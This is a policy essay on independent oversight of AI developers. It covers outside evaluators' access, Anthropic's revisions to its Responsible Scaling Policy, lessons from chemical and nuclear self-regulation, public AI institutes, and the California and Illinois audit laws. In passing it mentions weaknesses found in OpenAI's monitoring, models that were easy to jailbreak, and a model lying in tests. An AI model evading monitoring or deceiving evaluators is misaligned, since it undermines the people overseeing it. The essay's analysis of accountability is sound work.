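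Legal protection for outside researchers remained patchy. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said the law needed to explicitly cover testing for discrimination and harmful content, as well as security testing. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said there was no settled practice for whom to tell when a flaw affects several companies' products. Reuel and colleagues were still recommending safe harbours a year later.

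Geiger also said that real examples of abandoned research would help make the case for protection. A university lawyer's letter stopping a project would count, as would an account ban that ended one. A ban by itself is weaker evidence, since developers also ban people who are trying to cause harm. If independent tests of a company's models increased after it adopted a safe harbour, while tests of similar companies' models didn't, that would suggest its earlier terms had deterred people.

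### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Lawsuits can burden outside groups even when they aren't being sued. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News. At the time, OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for records of his group's contacts with journalists and former employees about the company's restructuring.

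Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. He said Encode had supported Musk's side in court, and that this raised questions about who was funding it and whether the critics were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project denied receiving money from Musk. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

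OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether an opponent in court was paying apparently independent critics. It could have learned most of this from a list of donors, and messages about a state bill were much less relevant. Responding also burdened the non-profits, since a small group has to find a lawyer and search its records. Johnston said the dispute had made it hard for his group to buy insurance.

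The public record doesn't show that the subpoenas reduced the groups' work. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, after OpenAI had served Calvin, and both men criticised the company openly afterwards. The subpoenas may have had more effect on groups that haven't spoken publicly. Researchers could look for this by asking small non-profits, in confidence, whether they had dropped plans to criticise a developer and why.

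### What funders think developers already do

A foundation may turn down a safety project because it assumes that OpenAI or Anthropic is already doing the work. That can be sensible, since an outsider who repeats a well-documented test may add little. But it is a mistake if the developer's results are secret or the project's purpose is to check them.

The counts of published papers cannot detect this, because rejected projects leave no papers. In the LessWrong count, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers. The next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10. If the largest funder decided that developers were already doing enough work on a subject, outside researchers would have few other places to apply for funding.

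Foundations could settle much of this by publishing anonymized reasons for rejection. Suppose a foundation rejects 80 proposals in a year and cites a developer's own research as the reason in 20 cases. An investigator could then check how many of those 20 projects went ahead with other funding, and whether the developer ever published the work that supposedly made them unnecessary. The opposite of crowding out would be a foundation paying outsiders to repeat or extend a developer's published finding.

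### Who is missing, and what goes untested

The African projects suggest that evaluators there have too few resources and too little control over how tests are run. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. They found no African evaluation body that has all three of its own computing power, permanent staff and a mandate lasting several years. Kenya's AI safety institute has the staff and the mandate, but there is no public record of it having its own computing power.

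The team examined three joint tests by an international network of public institutes to check whether poverty was the whole explanation. The network has ten members, mostly from rich countries. The institutes that led the tests also ran the models. Kenya and Canada were the only members with no recorded model runs in any of the tests. Canada is a rich country, so national income can't be the only reason. It is unclear from the documents whether either country wanted a larger role.

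Kenya's role grew between the second and third exercises. In the second it assessed answers in Kiswahili, and in the third it also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. This is the opposite of crowding out, although Singapore still ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring system. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test.

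Automated scoring can go wrong without that control. In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of answers, depending on the scoring model. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian member. A scorer might record a refusal even if the model had helped a fraudster write a convincing message in Hindi. The data don't prove that more local control would have prevented such errors, but native speakers are best placed to notice them.

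Small organisations and the people most exposed to harm are also scarce. Of Silva's 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the title or abstract, and none named Black communities. This is partly because Silva deliberately defined safety narrowly, as developers do, so most research on racial bias counted as ethics. But of the 254 papers focused on race, only 3 themselves described the harm as a safety problem.

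Researchers are studying racial harm, but mostly outside the field that informs developers' safety policies. Several papers found that filters meant to remove toxic language harm speakers of African American English. A safety team that reads only safety papers could miss this side effect of its own work. Silva notes that most developers' frameworks set no threshold for discrimination at which the company must act, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do.

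Emotional dependence on chatbots was another gap. Strauss and colleagues found 22 papers on persuasion, flattery and related behaviour up to March 2025, but none on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Less popular models also get little outside scrutiny, because evaluators concentrate on the best-known American and Chinese ones. A hospital that adopts a small regional model may find no independent evidence about it.

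### The comparison that would settle the question

Proving that outsiders were crowded out requires estimating what they would have done if the developer had acted differently. The most practical way to do this is to compare a subject the developer entered with a similar one it did not enter.

Suppose outsiders publish 100 papers a year on each of two subjects, and both have been growing at the same rate. A developer then hires heavily in the first. Three years later, outsiders publish 120 papers a year on the first subject and 150 on the second. Output has grown in both, but outsiders publish 30 fewer papers on the first than we would expect from the growth in the second. If they had published 180 on the first, the developer's arrival would appear to have attracted 30 more.

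The subjects must be similar. Developers probably hire where they expect breakthroughs, and the same expectations attract academics, so independent output in a subject where developers hire might keep growing despite heavy crowding out. An investigator can reduce this problem by using several comparison subjects and checking that their trends matched that subject's for some years before the hiring began. Papers also differ in value, so the investigator should separately count studies that test a developer's claims or report a serious flaw.

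A lottery would give a clearer answer for access programmes. If 300 qualified researchers apply for 100 sets of credits, the developer could choose the recipients at random. Two years later, an independent team could compare how many safety papers the recipients and the other 200 had published, and whether recipients were less likely to criticise the developer. If recipients published 60 papers per 100 people and the others 40, the credits probably added 20 papers per 100 people. A lottery can't measure the effect on people who never apply, so the developer would need to advertise the programme well beyond the universities it already works with.

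## Weighing a developer's safety benefits against the exclusion of others

A developer could crowd out some independent research and still leave the public safer, if its own safety work prevented more harm than the lost research would have. Anyone who uses this argument to defend excluding others should also show that the developer could not have done its safety work without excluding them.

### What a developer can do that others can't

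Developers can see a new model's faults before anyone else, because they train it and use it internally before release. They can also fix what they find. METR and Redwood discovered weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, for example, but only OpenAI could repair them.

A developer can also act before a law exists. Legislators find it hard to write rules for a danger that no model yet poses, and a bill can take years to pass, while a company can adopt a safeguard as soon as its managers agree. If the safeguard works and costs little, rivals may copy it to avoid looking careless.

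Leaving this work mainly to developers has drawbacks, though. A developer's testers often think like the people who built the model, so they tend to overlook the same problems. A developer may also write rules that fit its own methods. Suppose one company keeps its model from helping with biological weapons by screening conversations, and another does so by removing dangerous material from the training data. If the first company's practice becomes the standard, the second company's model may fail it despite being equally safe. People also have little reason to believe a company that calls its own product safe, even when the company is right.

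### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind from a developer. It consisted of conditional promises. For instance, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't introduce the required safeguards before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had described the safeguards for the nearest levels in detail and left the higher ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

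To comply with the policy, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. In May 2025 it activated stricter safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons. California didn't pass its AI safety law, SB 53, until four months later.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, promised governments that they would publish such frameworks and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says the voluntary frameworks helped inform these rules.

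Anthropic probably deserves some credit for the spread of safety frameworks, but it's hard to say how much. Some of the 11 companies may have acted because governments asked them to in Seoul, and others might have written a framework anyway. Internal drafts or staff accounts could show whether a rival adopted a particular safeguard because Anthropic had.

Other companies also copied Anthropic's focus on catastrophic risks. Silva found, for example, that most developers' frameworks set no threshold for discrimination. People who worry more about biased hiring software than about engineered viruses had little say in this choice, although it influenced what legislators later required.

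### The pledge to pause, and who could change it

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but no longer committed to protecting its models from theft by state-level attackers, and instead listed this as a recommendation for the whole industry.

One reason Anthropic gave was that its models had come close to some thresholds, but its tests couldn't establish whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and more powerful models appear before such trials finish.

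In the July update to its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic's main reason against pausing alone was competition. It argues that if one developer paused and others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is more persuasive for a long pause than for a short one. A developer that waits two years to finish a safeguard might fall too far behind to compete, but one that waits a month probably won't.

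Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A report that finds the risk too high but defends the release anyway won't provoke the same reaction as a pause. Still, they prefer the rewrite to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. They also note Anthropic's argument that the old pledge gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold.

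Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones. It also promised a roadmap of safety goals and said it would grade its own progress on them. Williams and Freund say no other developer gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. The public therefore knows more about the risks Anthropic is taking, but has less assurance that the company will stop if those risks become too high.

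The pledge was never as firm as it looked. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened this exception to cover cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think Anthropic was binding itself, although it had always been able to revise the policy.

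| Version | Selected changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Allowed up to six months between full assessments instead of three | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must stop | Looser |
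| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause. Added Risk Reports and the roadmap | Looser on action, stricter on reporting |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Required Anthropic to disclose redactions. Guaranteed the full reports to at least 200 employees instead of all those with regular clearance | Mixed |

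Several of these changes corrected problems. Anthropic had found, for example, that assessing models every three months left its teams too little time to improve their methods. But the company's leaders propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust, which is meant to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

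When a developer can revise its own promise, the promise offers the least protection when it becomes hard to keep, because the developer then has the most reason to change it. By then, other people may have relied on it. A foundation might have turned down a project on when to halt dangerous training because Anthropic had promised to halt, or a legislator might have left a similar duty out of a bill for the same reason. The duty to publish a framework is more secure because Anthropic can't repeal the laws that now require one.

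Anthropic also controls the definitions. In April 2026 and again in July, it revised its threshold for models that automate AI research. In the July version, Anthropic crosses the threshold if, among other things, AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. It must then get outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but it used a different baseline and measure, so the estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic decides whether it has, and would take on the extra duties if so.

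Anthropic could give 60 days' notice before loosening a rule and still keep its freedom to correct mistakes. It could also apply the old rule to any model already in training, so that it couldn't weaken a safeguard just because that model was about to fail it. Stricter rules could take effect immediately.

### How much an outsider can add

To illustrate what a developer loses by working alone, suppose an AI model has 100 serious flaws and the developer's staff find 80. An outsider who finds half of the remaining 20 leaves 10 undetected, while one who shares the staff's blind spots and finds only a tenth leaves 18.

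If the staff find a share *d* of the flaws and the outsider finds a share *q* of the rest, together they miss a share (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*). The outsider's value depends on *q*, which can differ greatly from the share of all flaws the outsider would find. The table adds assumptions about how many of the 80 flaws the staff find each outsider also finds.

| | Outsider with similar blind spots | Outsider with different blind spots |
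|---|---|---|
| Finds among the staff's 80 flaws | 75 | 40 |
| Finds among the 20 the staff missed | 2 | 10 |
| Total found | 77 | 50 |
| Flaws that everyone missed | 18 | 10 |

The similar outsider finds more flaws in total than the one who thinks differently, and would also spot more on an entrance test made up of known flaws, 94 per cent compared with 50 per cent. A developer that chose evaluators by such a test would pick the one who adds less. Hiring more similar outsiders would help only slowly. Even if each newcomer found a tenth of the remaining flaws, the developer would need seven of them to do better than the one outsider who thinks differently.

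Using similar evaluators can also lead people to underestimate how many flaws remain. The total can be estimated by multiplying the numbers of flaws that two teams found and dividing by the number that both found. The staff and the different outsider have 40 flaws in common, so the estimate is 80 × 50 ÷ 40, or 100, which is correct. With the similar outsider, it is 80 × 77 ÷ 75, or about 82. Those two teams have found 82 flaws between them, so they would conclude that almost none were left, when there were 18. The method is reliable only if the teams find flaws independently, which isn't the case when they share the same training and habits.

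When choosing outsiders, developers should ask what each candidate has found that others missed. A fraud investigator or a native Hindi speaker may find fewer flaws than a former company employee, but more of those flaws may be new.

The illustration is too simple in several ways. It treats all flaws as equal, although one that helps someone make a deadly virus could matter more than the other 99. Unless someone knows how many flaws there are, nobody can know that the staff found 80 per cent of them. And if the developer ignores the ten flaws that an outsider finds, nobody is any safer.

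The shares of flaws that staff and outsiders find can also change. Staff might take less care if they expect someone else to check their work. If they found only 70 flaws, an outsider who found half of the rest would leave 15, which is worse than 10 but still better than 20. A developer can make a good evaluator nearly as ineffective as a poor one by restricting access. Someone who could find half of the remaining flaws with full access might find only a fifth with the public version, leaving 16.

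### What happened when other industries policed themselves

According to Nash, trade associations acted as environmental regulators only in industries that people saw as unsafe or untrustworthy. The American chemical industry was one of them. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and relations with neighbours.

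King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members assessed their own progress on the codes, and nobody outside had to verify it. The codes required activities rather than results, so a company could meet the waste-reduction code by using less office paper. The association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit. Companies that emitted more than expected were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly.

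Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, so the programme may not have made members any worse. It may also have helped the whole industry, which a comparison of members with non-members would miss. Total emissions fell by nearly half, and non-members improved faster after the programme began, although members didn't.

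A later study of accidents was more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Because safer companies might have been more likely to join, the study used a statistical method which assumed that regulators' pressure over pollution pushed companies to join but didn't affect accidents directly. By this method, membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. The first method could overstate the benefit, because a manager under pressure over pollution might also become more careful about explosions.

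Both findings could be right. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its plant, while emissions mainly harm other people. If that explains why the findings differ, voluntary rules should work better against the theft of a developer's models, which hurts the developer, than against a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

A shared code can benefit companies in other ways. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. This gives companies a reason to want a code even if it doesn't change how they behave. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when one company falls short. A company can therefore benefit from the code's reputation while leaving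 the work to others.

American nuclear operators seem to have done better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes its self-regulation as a surprising success. But he studied a single industry, and the government also tightened its rules after the accident, so we can't tell from his book how much the institute achieved by itself.

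The institute also had outside backing. King and Lenox report that it twice gave its own assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Devanney, a commentator who has a low opinion of the commission's inspectors, says a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few, and an accident at one can damage them all. But regulation limited competition between nuclear operators, whereas AI developers compete fiercely, and no comparable regulator backs the standards authority they are planning.

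*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which kept their promises to police themselves. Plants were more likely to do so if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor records were less likely to follow through. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short) likewise found that toxic accidents declined among self-policing plants with clean records, but found no such evidence for plants with worse records.

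By these standards, Anthropic's 2023 policy had one advantage, since no law forced the company to adopt it. But nobody outside Anthropic could closely monitor whether the company followed it. Short told Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, that activists can provide "another source of surveillance". A developer that keeps critics away from its models therefore also weakens one of the pressures that make voluntary promises work.

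Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a regulator's legal power may not be enough to stop an unsafe product. The US Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees certify parts of the aircraft on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. In 2020 a US House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the regulator and that the delegation created conflicts of interest. Delegation doesn't inevitably lead to disaster, since the regulator had delegated such work for decades while flying became much safer. But the regulator had the power to refuse to certify the 737 MAX and didn't use it, partly because it depended on Boeing for the facts.

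### Conditions for leaving a developer in charge

Most of the benefits of a developer's safety work don't depend on excluding others. Anthropic could have built the same classifiers and also let qualified outsiders test them. The fair comparison is therefore between the same safety work with and without outside checks. Five conditions would preserve most of the benefits while limiting the drawbacks.

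| Condition | Evidence for it | Anthropic's policy, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside can enforce the promise | The nuclear institute, and plants under the Clean Air Act | Partly. Laws require a published framework, but much of the policy remains voluntary |
| Others can check whether the claim is true | Responsible Care's codes required activities without specifying results | Partly. A late report is obvious, but a "strong argument" for safety is a matter of opinion |
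| The methods are public | King and Lenox could test the industry's claims only because emissions data existed | Partly. Anthropic describes its tests but can redact details |
| Qualified outsiders can repeat the test | The aviation regulator depended on Boeing's account | Rarely. The policy provides for reviews of reports, with no general right to rerun tests |
| The author can't loosen the rules without notice | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause | No |

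A developer that met all five could reasonably run most of its own tests. For example, before testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could announce what score would delay the release and publish the general method, while keeping the questions secret. A public institute could then rerun the test on the same version of the model and report whether it got the same score, so the public wouldn't have to rely on the developer's word.

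A developer can make checkable claims and let outsiders repeat its tests from the first day, but enforcement may have to come later. Legislators couldn't have written a good law in 2023 about capabilities that no model yet had, and waiting for one would have meant losing the main advantage of acting early. Once developers have tried voluntary rules, legislators can decide which have worked well enough to make compulsory.

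The right to repeat a test also needs limits, because no developer can accommodate everyone who asks. A developer could reserve a fixed number of places each year and let an outside body fill them, with some kept for people who have never worked for a developer. Otherwise, the developer might formally meet the condition by always inviting evaluators who overlook the same problems it does.

The chemical industry's treatment of its outside advisers shows why these rights shouldn't depend on goodwill. *Environmental Ethics*, an essay critical of self-regulation, reports that the industry abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and the panel's successor in 2006. Anthropic's trust has firmer power than those panels did, since it can demand an outside review and approve the reviewer, but the board need only consult the trust before changing the policy that grants this power.

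### Which exclusions security requires

Some exclusions protect the public. If someone stole a copy of a powerful model, the developer couldn't get it back, and anyone who obtained it could try to remove the model's safeguards. A developer is therefore right to let very few people copy such a model. But evaluators can usually work on the developer's machines without a copy, so the risk of theft seldom justifies excluding them altogether.

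Anthropic's policy lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redacting a Risk Report, and allows for others. Redactions for public safety and privacy protect people outside the company, while those for intellectual property mainly protect Anthropic. Redactions for legal compliance could protect either, because legal compliance includes contracts with third parties. A developer could sign a confidentiality agreement with a customer and then cite it to withhold an embarrassing failure.

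A developer's claim that it must withhold material for security is easier to judge if it says what harm would follow from showing the material to a particular person. Publishing instructions for defeating a safeguard could help thousands of criminals, but showing them to one vetted researcher in a secure room is far less risky. Knowing how many times a model lied in a test would hardly help an attacker, so a developer that withholds that number probably has a reason other than security.

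Anthropic promises to show its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, so it is hard to argue that one more carefully vetted reader would be too dangerous, though an outsider might also advise a competitor. The company accepts such a reader in its rules for formal reviews, which let it redact a reviewer's copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive. It could apply the same rule to every Risk Report, but a review is currently required only if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated research threshold, or if the trust asks for one.

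Security also can't justify choosing outsiders by their opinions. If two researchers have the same qualifications, pass the same background check and agree to use the same locked laptop, admitting the one who has praised the developer and rejecting the one who has criticised it protects only the developer. Outsiders can look for this pattern if the developer publishes how many applicants it rejected and why, without naming them.

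## Public institutes and laws as a check on developers

Developers can withdraw the access they give outsiders, but a public body with the right legal powers doesn't need their permission. In late 2026, however, most government testers still did, and the newest American laws left much of the checking to private auditors paid by the developers.

### What a public body can do that a private evaluator can't

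A law can entitle a public body to demand a developer's records and to fine the developer if it refuses. Without such power, Transluce had to accept OpenAI's terms or go without access, so it agreed not to publish results on internal-only models. A regulator with a legal right to test those models could require access to them, and could return after a harsh report even if the developer disliked it.

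The law can also let a public body publish information that a developer would rather keep private. Regulators usually have to protect trade secrets, but an official or a judge decides what counts as one, rather than the company.

Taxes can fund public institutes, so no developer or donor can end their work by withdrawing support. A legislature can still cut their funding, and public pay scales make it hard for them to compete with developers for staff.

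The table shows how far three public bodies have these powers. Its funding and staff figures date from 2024 and 2025, so they are only a rough guide to scale.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | Part of the standards agency NIST, with no statute giving it power over developers | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act |
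| Can compel access | No | No | Yes, for general-purpose models offered in the EU |
| Can publish without consent | Not if it has agreed to keep the information confidential | Not if it has agreed to keep the information confidential | Partly, since it must protect trade secrets |
| Public money | About £66 million a year | Up to $10 million for 2024 | About €46.5 million to start with |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team | More than 125, many of them not testers |

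Only the AI Office can compel a developer to do anything. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let it require documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if officials suspect a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then tell the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market.

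Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The powers are too new to have much of a track record, and they may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally and never offers in the EU.

The American institute is much smaller. METR's $71 million in recent commitments is about seven times what Congress allowed the institute for 2024, although METR may spend that money over several years.

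### How public institutes come to depend on developers

The British and American institutes test unreleased models because developers let them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements have enabled useful work, but no law requires either company to renew them. The institute is therefore in much the same position as METR or Apollo when it has unwelcome findings to report.

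Publication may also depend on what the developer accepts. In May 2024 the British institute published test results for five models under code names such as Red and Blue. It reported that all five were easy to jailbreak but did not name the companies that made them, so a hospital could not use the results to choose between them.

Staff move between the institutes and developers in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Neither move is evidence of wrongdoing, but officials, like METR's staff, should stop working on a developer's models as soon as they begin job talks with it.

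The British institute also takes some money from developers. Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic support its Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers, and OpenAI pledged about $7.5 million in 2026. The money pays for research, not for the institute's own tests, and some of it probably reaches researchers who would otherwise have no funding. But METR's funding rules would forbid METR to accept it. An official who wants OpenAI to renew its contribution still has a reason to keep the company happy. The institute could remove most of that pressure by having another public body collect the donations and choose the recipients.

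### Dependence on the government of the day

A public institute can be independent of developers and still lose its mandate after an election. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and on 2 June 2026 signed a new one that created a voluntary review of models before release. The United States had neither the reporting requirement nor the voluntary review for more than 16 months.

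The institutes' priorities have changed as well. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the technology secretary said it would not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June, when the commerce secretary made it industry's main government contact for testing. Researchers who had relied on either institute to examine discrimination would have had to look elsewhere, though these changes could have happened without any developer asking for them.

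National governments can also stop other public bodies from acting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a state House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate. The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but the senators' own accounts would be better evidence.

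A statute is harder to undo than an order, because repealing it takes a vote. Several years of guaranteed funding and a director whom ministers can't dismiss without cause would give an institute further protection. The limit on dismissal would also make a bad director harder to remove, so the law should require the institute to report regularly to the legislature.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two bills that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved evaluators, and AB 1405 regulates anyone who audits compliance with California's AI rules.

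*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must show their qualifications, methods and safeguards against conflicts of interest. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing a verifier, for instance over a conflict of interest or a misleading application.

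Developers don't have to hire a verifier. A developer that does may pay the verifier a market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each verifier reports to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company. A developer that receives an alarming assessment has no duty under SB 813 to publish it, fix the problem or tell the state.

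Under the law, a developer's audit to a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but it doesn't decide the case. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the 2025 version of the bill would have given certified developers a powerful defence against civil liability. A later version, which a California Assembly committee analysed, would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The final law has neither the defence nor the commission.

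Removing the commission weakened the bill from the public's point of view, but developers also lost the legal defence, which they had reason to want. Whether either change amounts to capture depends on who asked for it, and the drafts alone can't show that.

SB 813 also requires the agency to convene working groups on standards and criteria, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency need only consult unions, consumer groups and other civil society organisations "as appropriate". This guarantees seats for industry but not for the people most likely to raise discrimination or working conditions. The agency can correct this without a new law by inviting them into the groups and paying for their time.

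AB 1405 (text in CalMatters, 2026) requires the same agency to set up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling or carrying out audits of a company's compliance with state AI law. They must list their certifications and describe their methods, but they don't have to pass an examination, and the register must state that California doesn't endorse them.

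The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must list each deficiency, suggest a remedy where appropriate, and identify any material gaps in the access the auditor received. AB 1405 doesn't require the company to adopt the suggested remedies. The law punishes only auditors, whom the agency can remove from the register or refer to the state's attorney general after giving them a chance to respond.

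The rules on jobs are stricter than AEF-1's checklist. People working on an audit may not seek or negotiate employment with the audited company during the audit. The auditor also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a material role at the company in the work being audited. If these rules had applied to METR's review of Anthropic, the evaluator who was discussing a job with the company would have had to stop the talks or leave the team. They probably wouldn't have applied, because METR was measuring the speed of AI development, not compliance with California law.

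An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law dropped that ban, so an auditor can seek a job at the company days after signing the report. Restoring the ban for lead auditors would cover the people with the most influence over the findings without making the whole profession unattractive.

Neither law stops an academic from testing a public chatbot for bias, because the test doesn't examine a company's internal controls. However, the academic has no safe harbour under either law against an account ban or a lawsuit.

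### Illinois' compulsory audit

Illinois goes further with SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the only state law that requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.

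The developer chooses the auditor without needing a state official's approval, but the auditor must be competent and must have worked with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

The auditor has a legal right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. This puts it in a stronger position than Apollo or Transluce, whose requests OpenAI could decline. The developer can still make the auditor work on site, limit note-taking and impose confidentiality.

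The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. It can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or for legal reasons, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. The law exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. But it doesn't give officials a clear right to one, which is an odd omission in a law meant to make companies accountable to the state.

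After a bad finding, the attorney general can sue the developer for failing to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity, or a court case that makes customers nervous, than about the fine.

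The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act and the framework the developer wrote for itself, so even a good audit wouldn't prove that a model is safe. If a company replaced a promise to pause training with a promise to write a report, it would have to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The next auditor would then check whether the company had written the report.

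The Act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that contributes, in one of a few listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The audit would not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of people worse medical advice in one language than in another.

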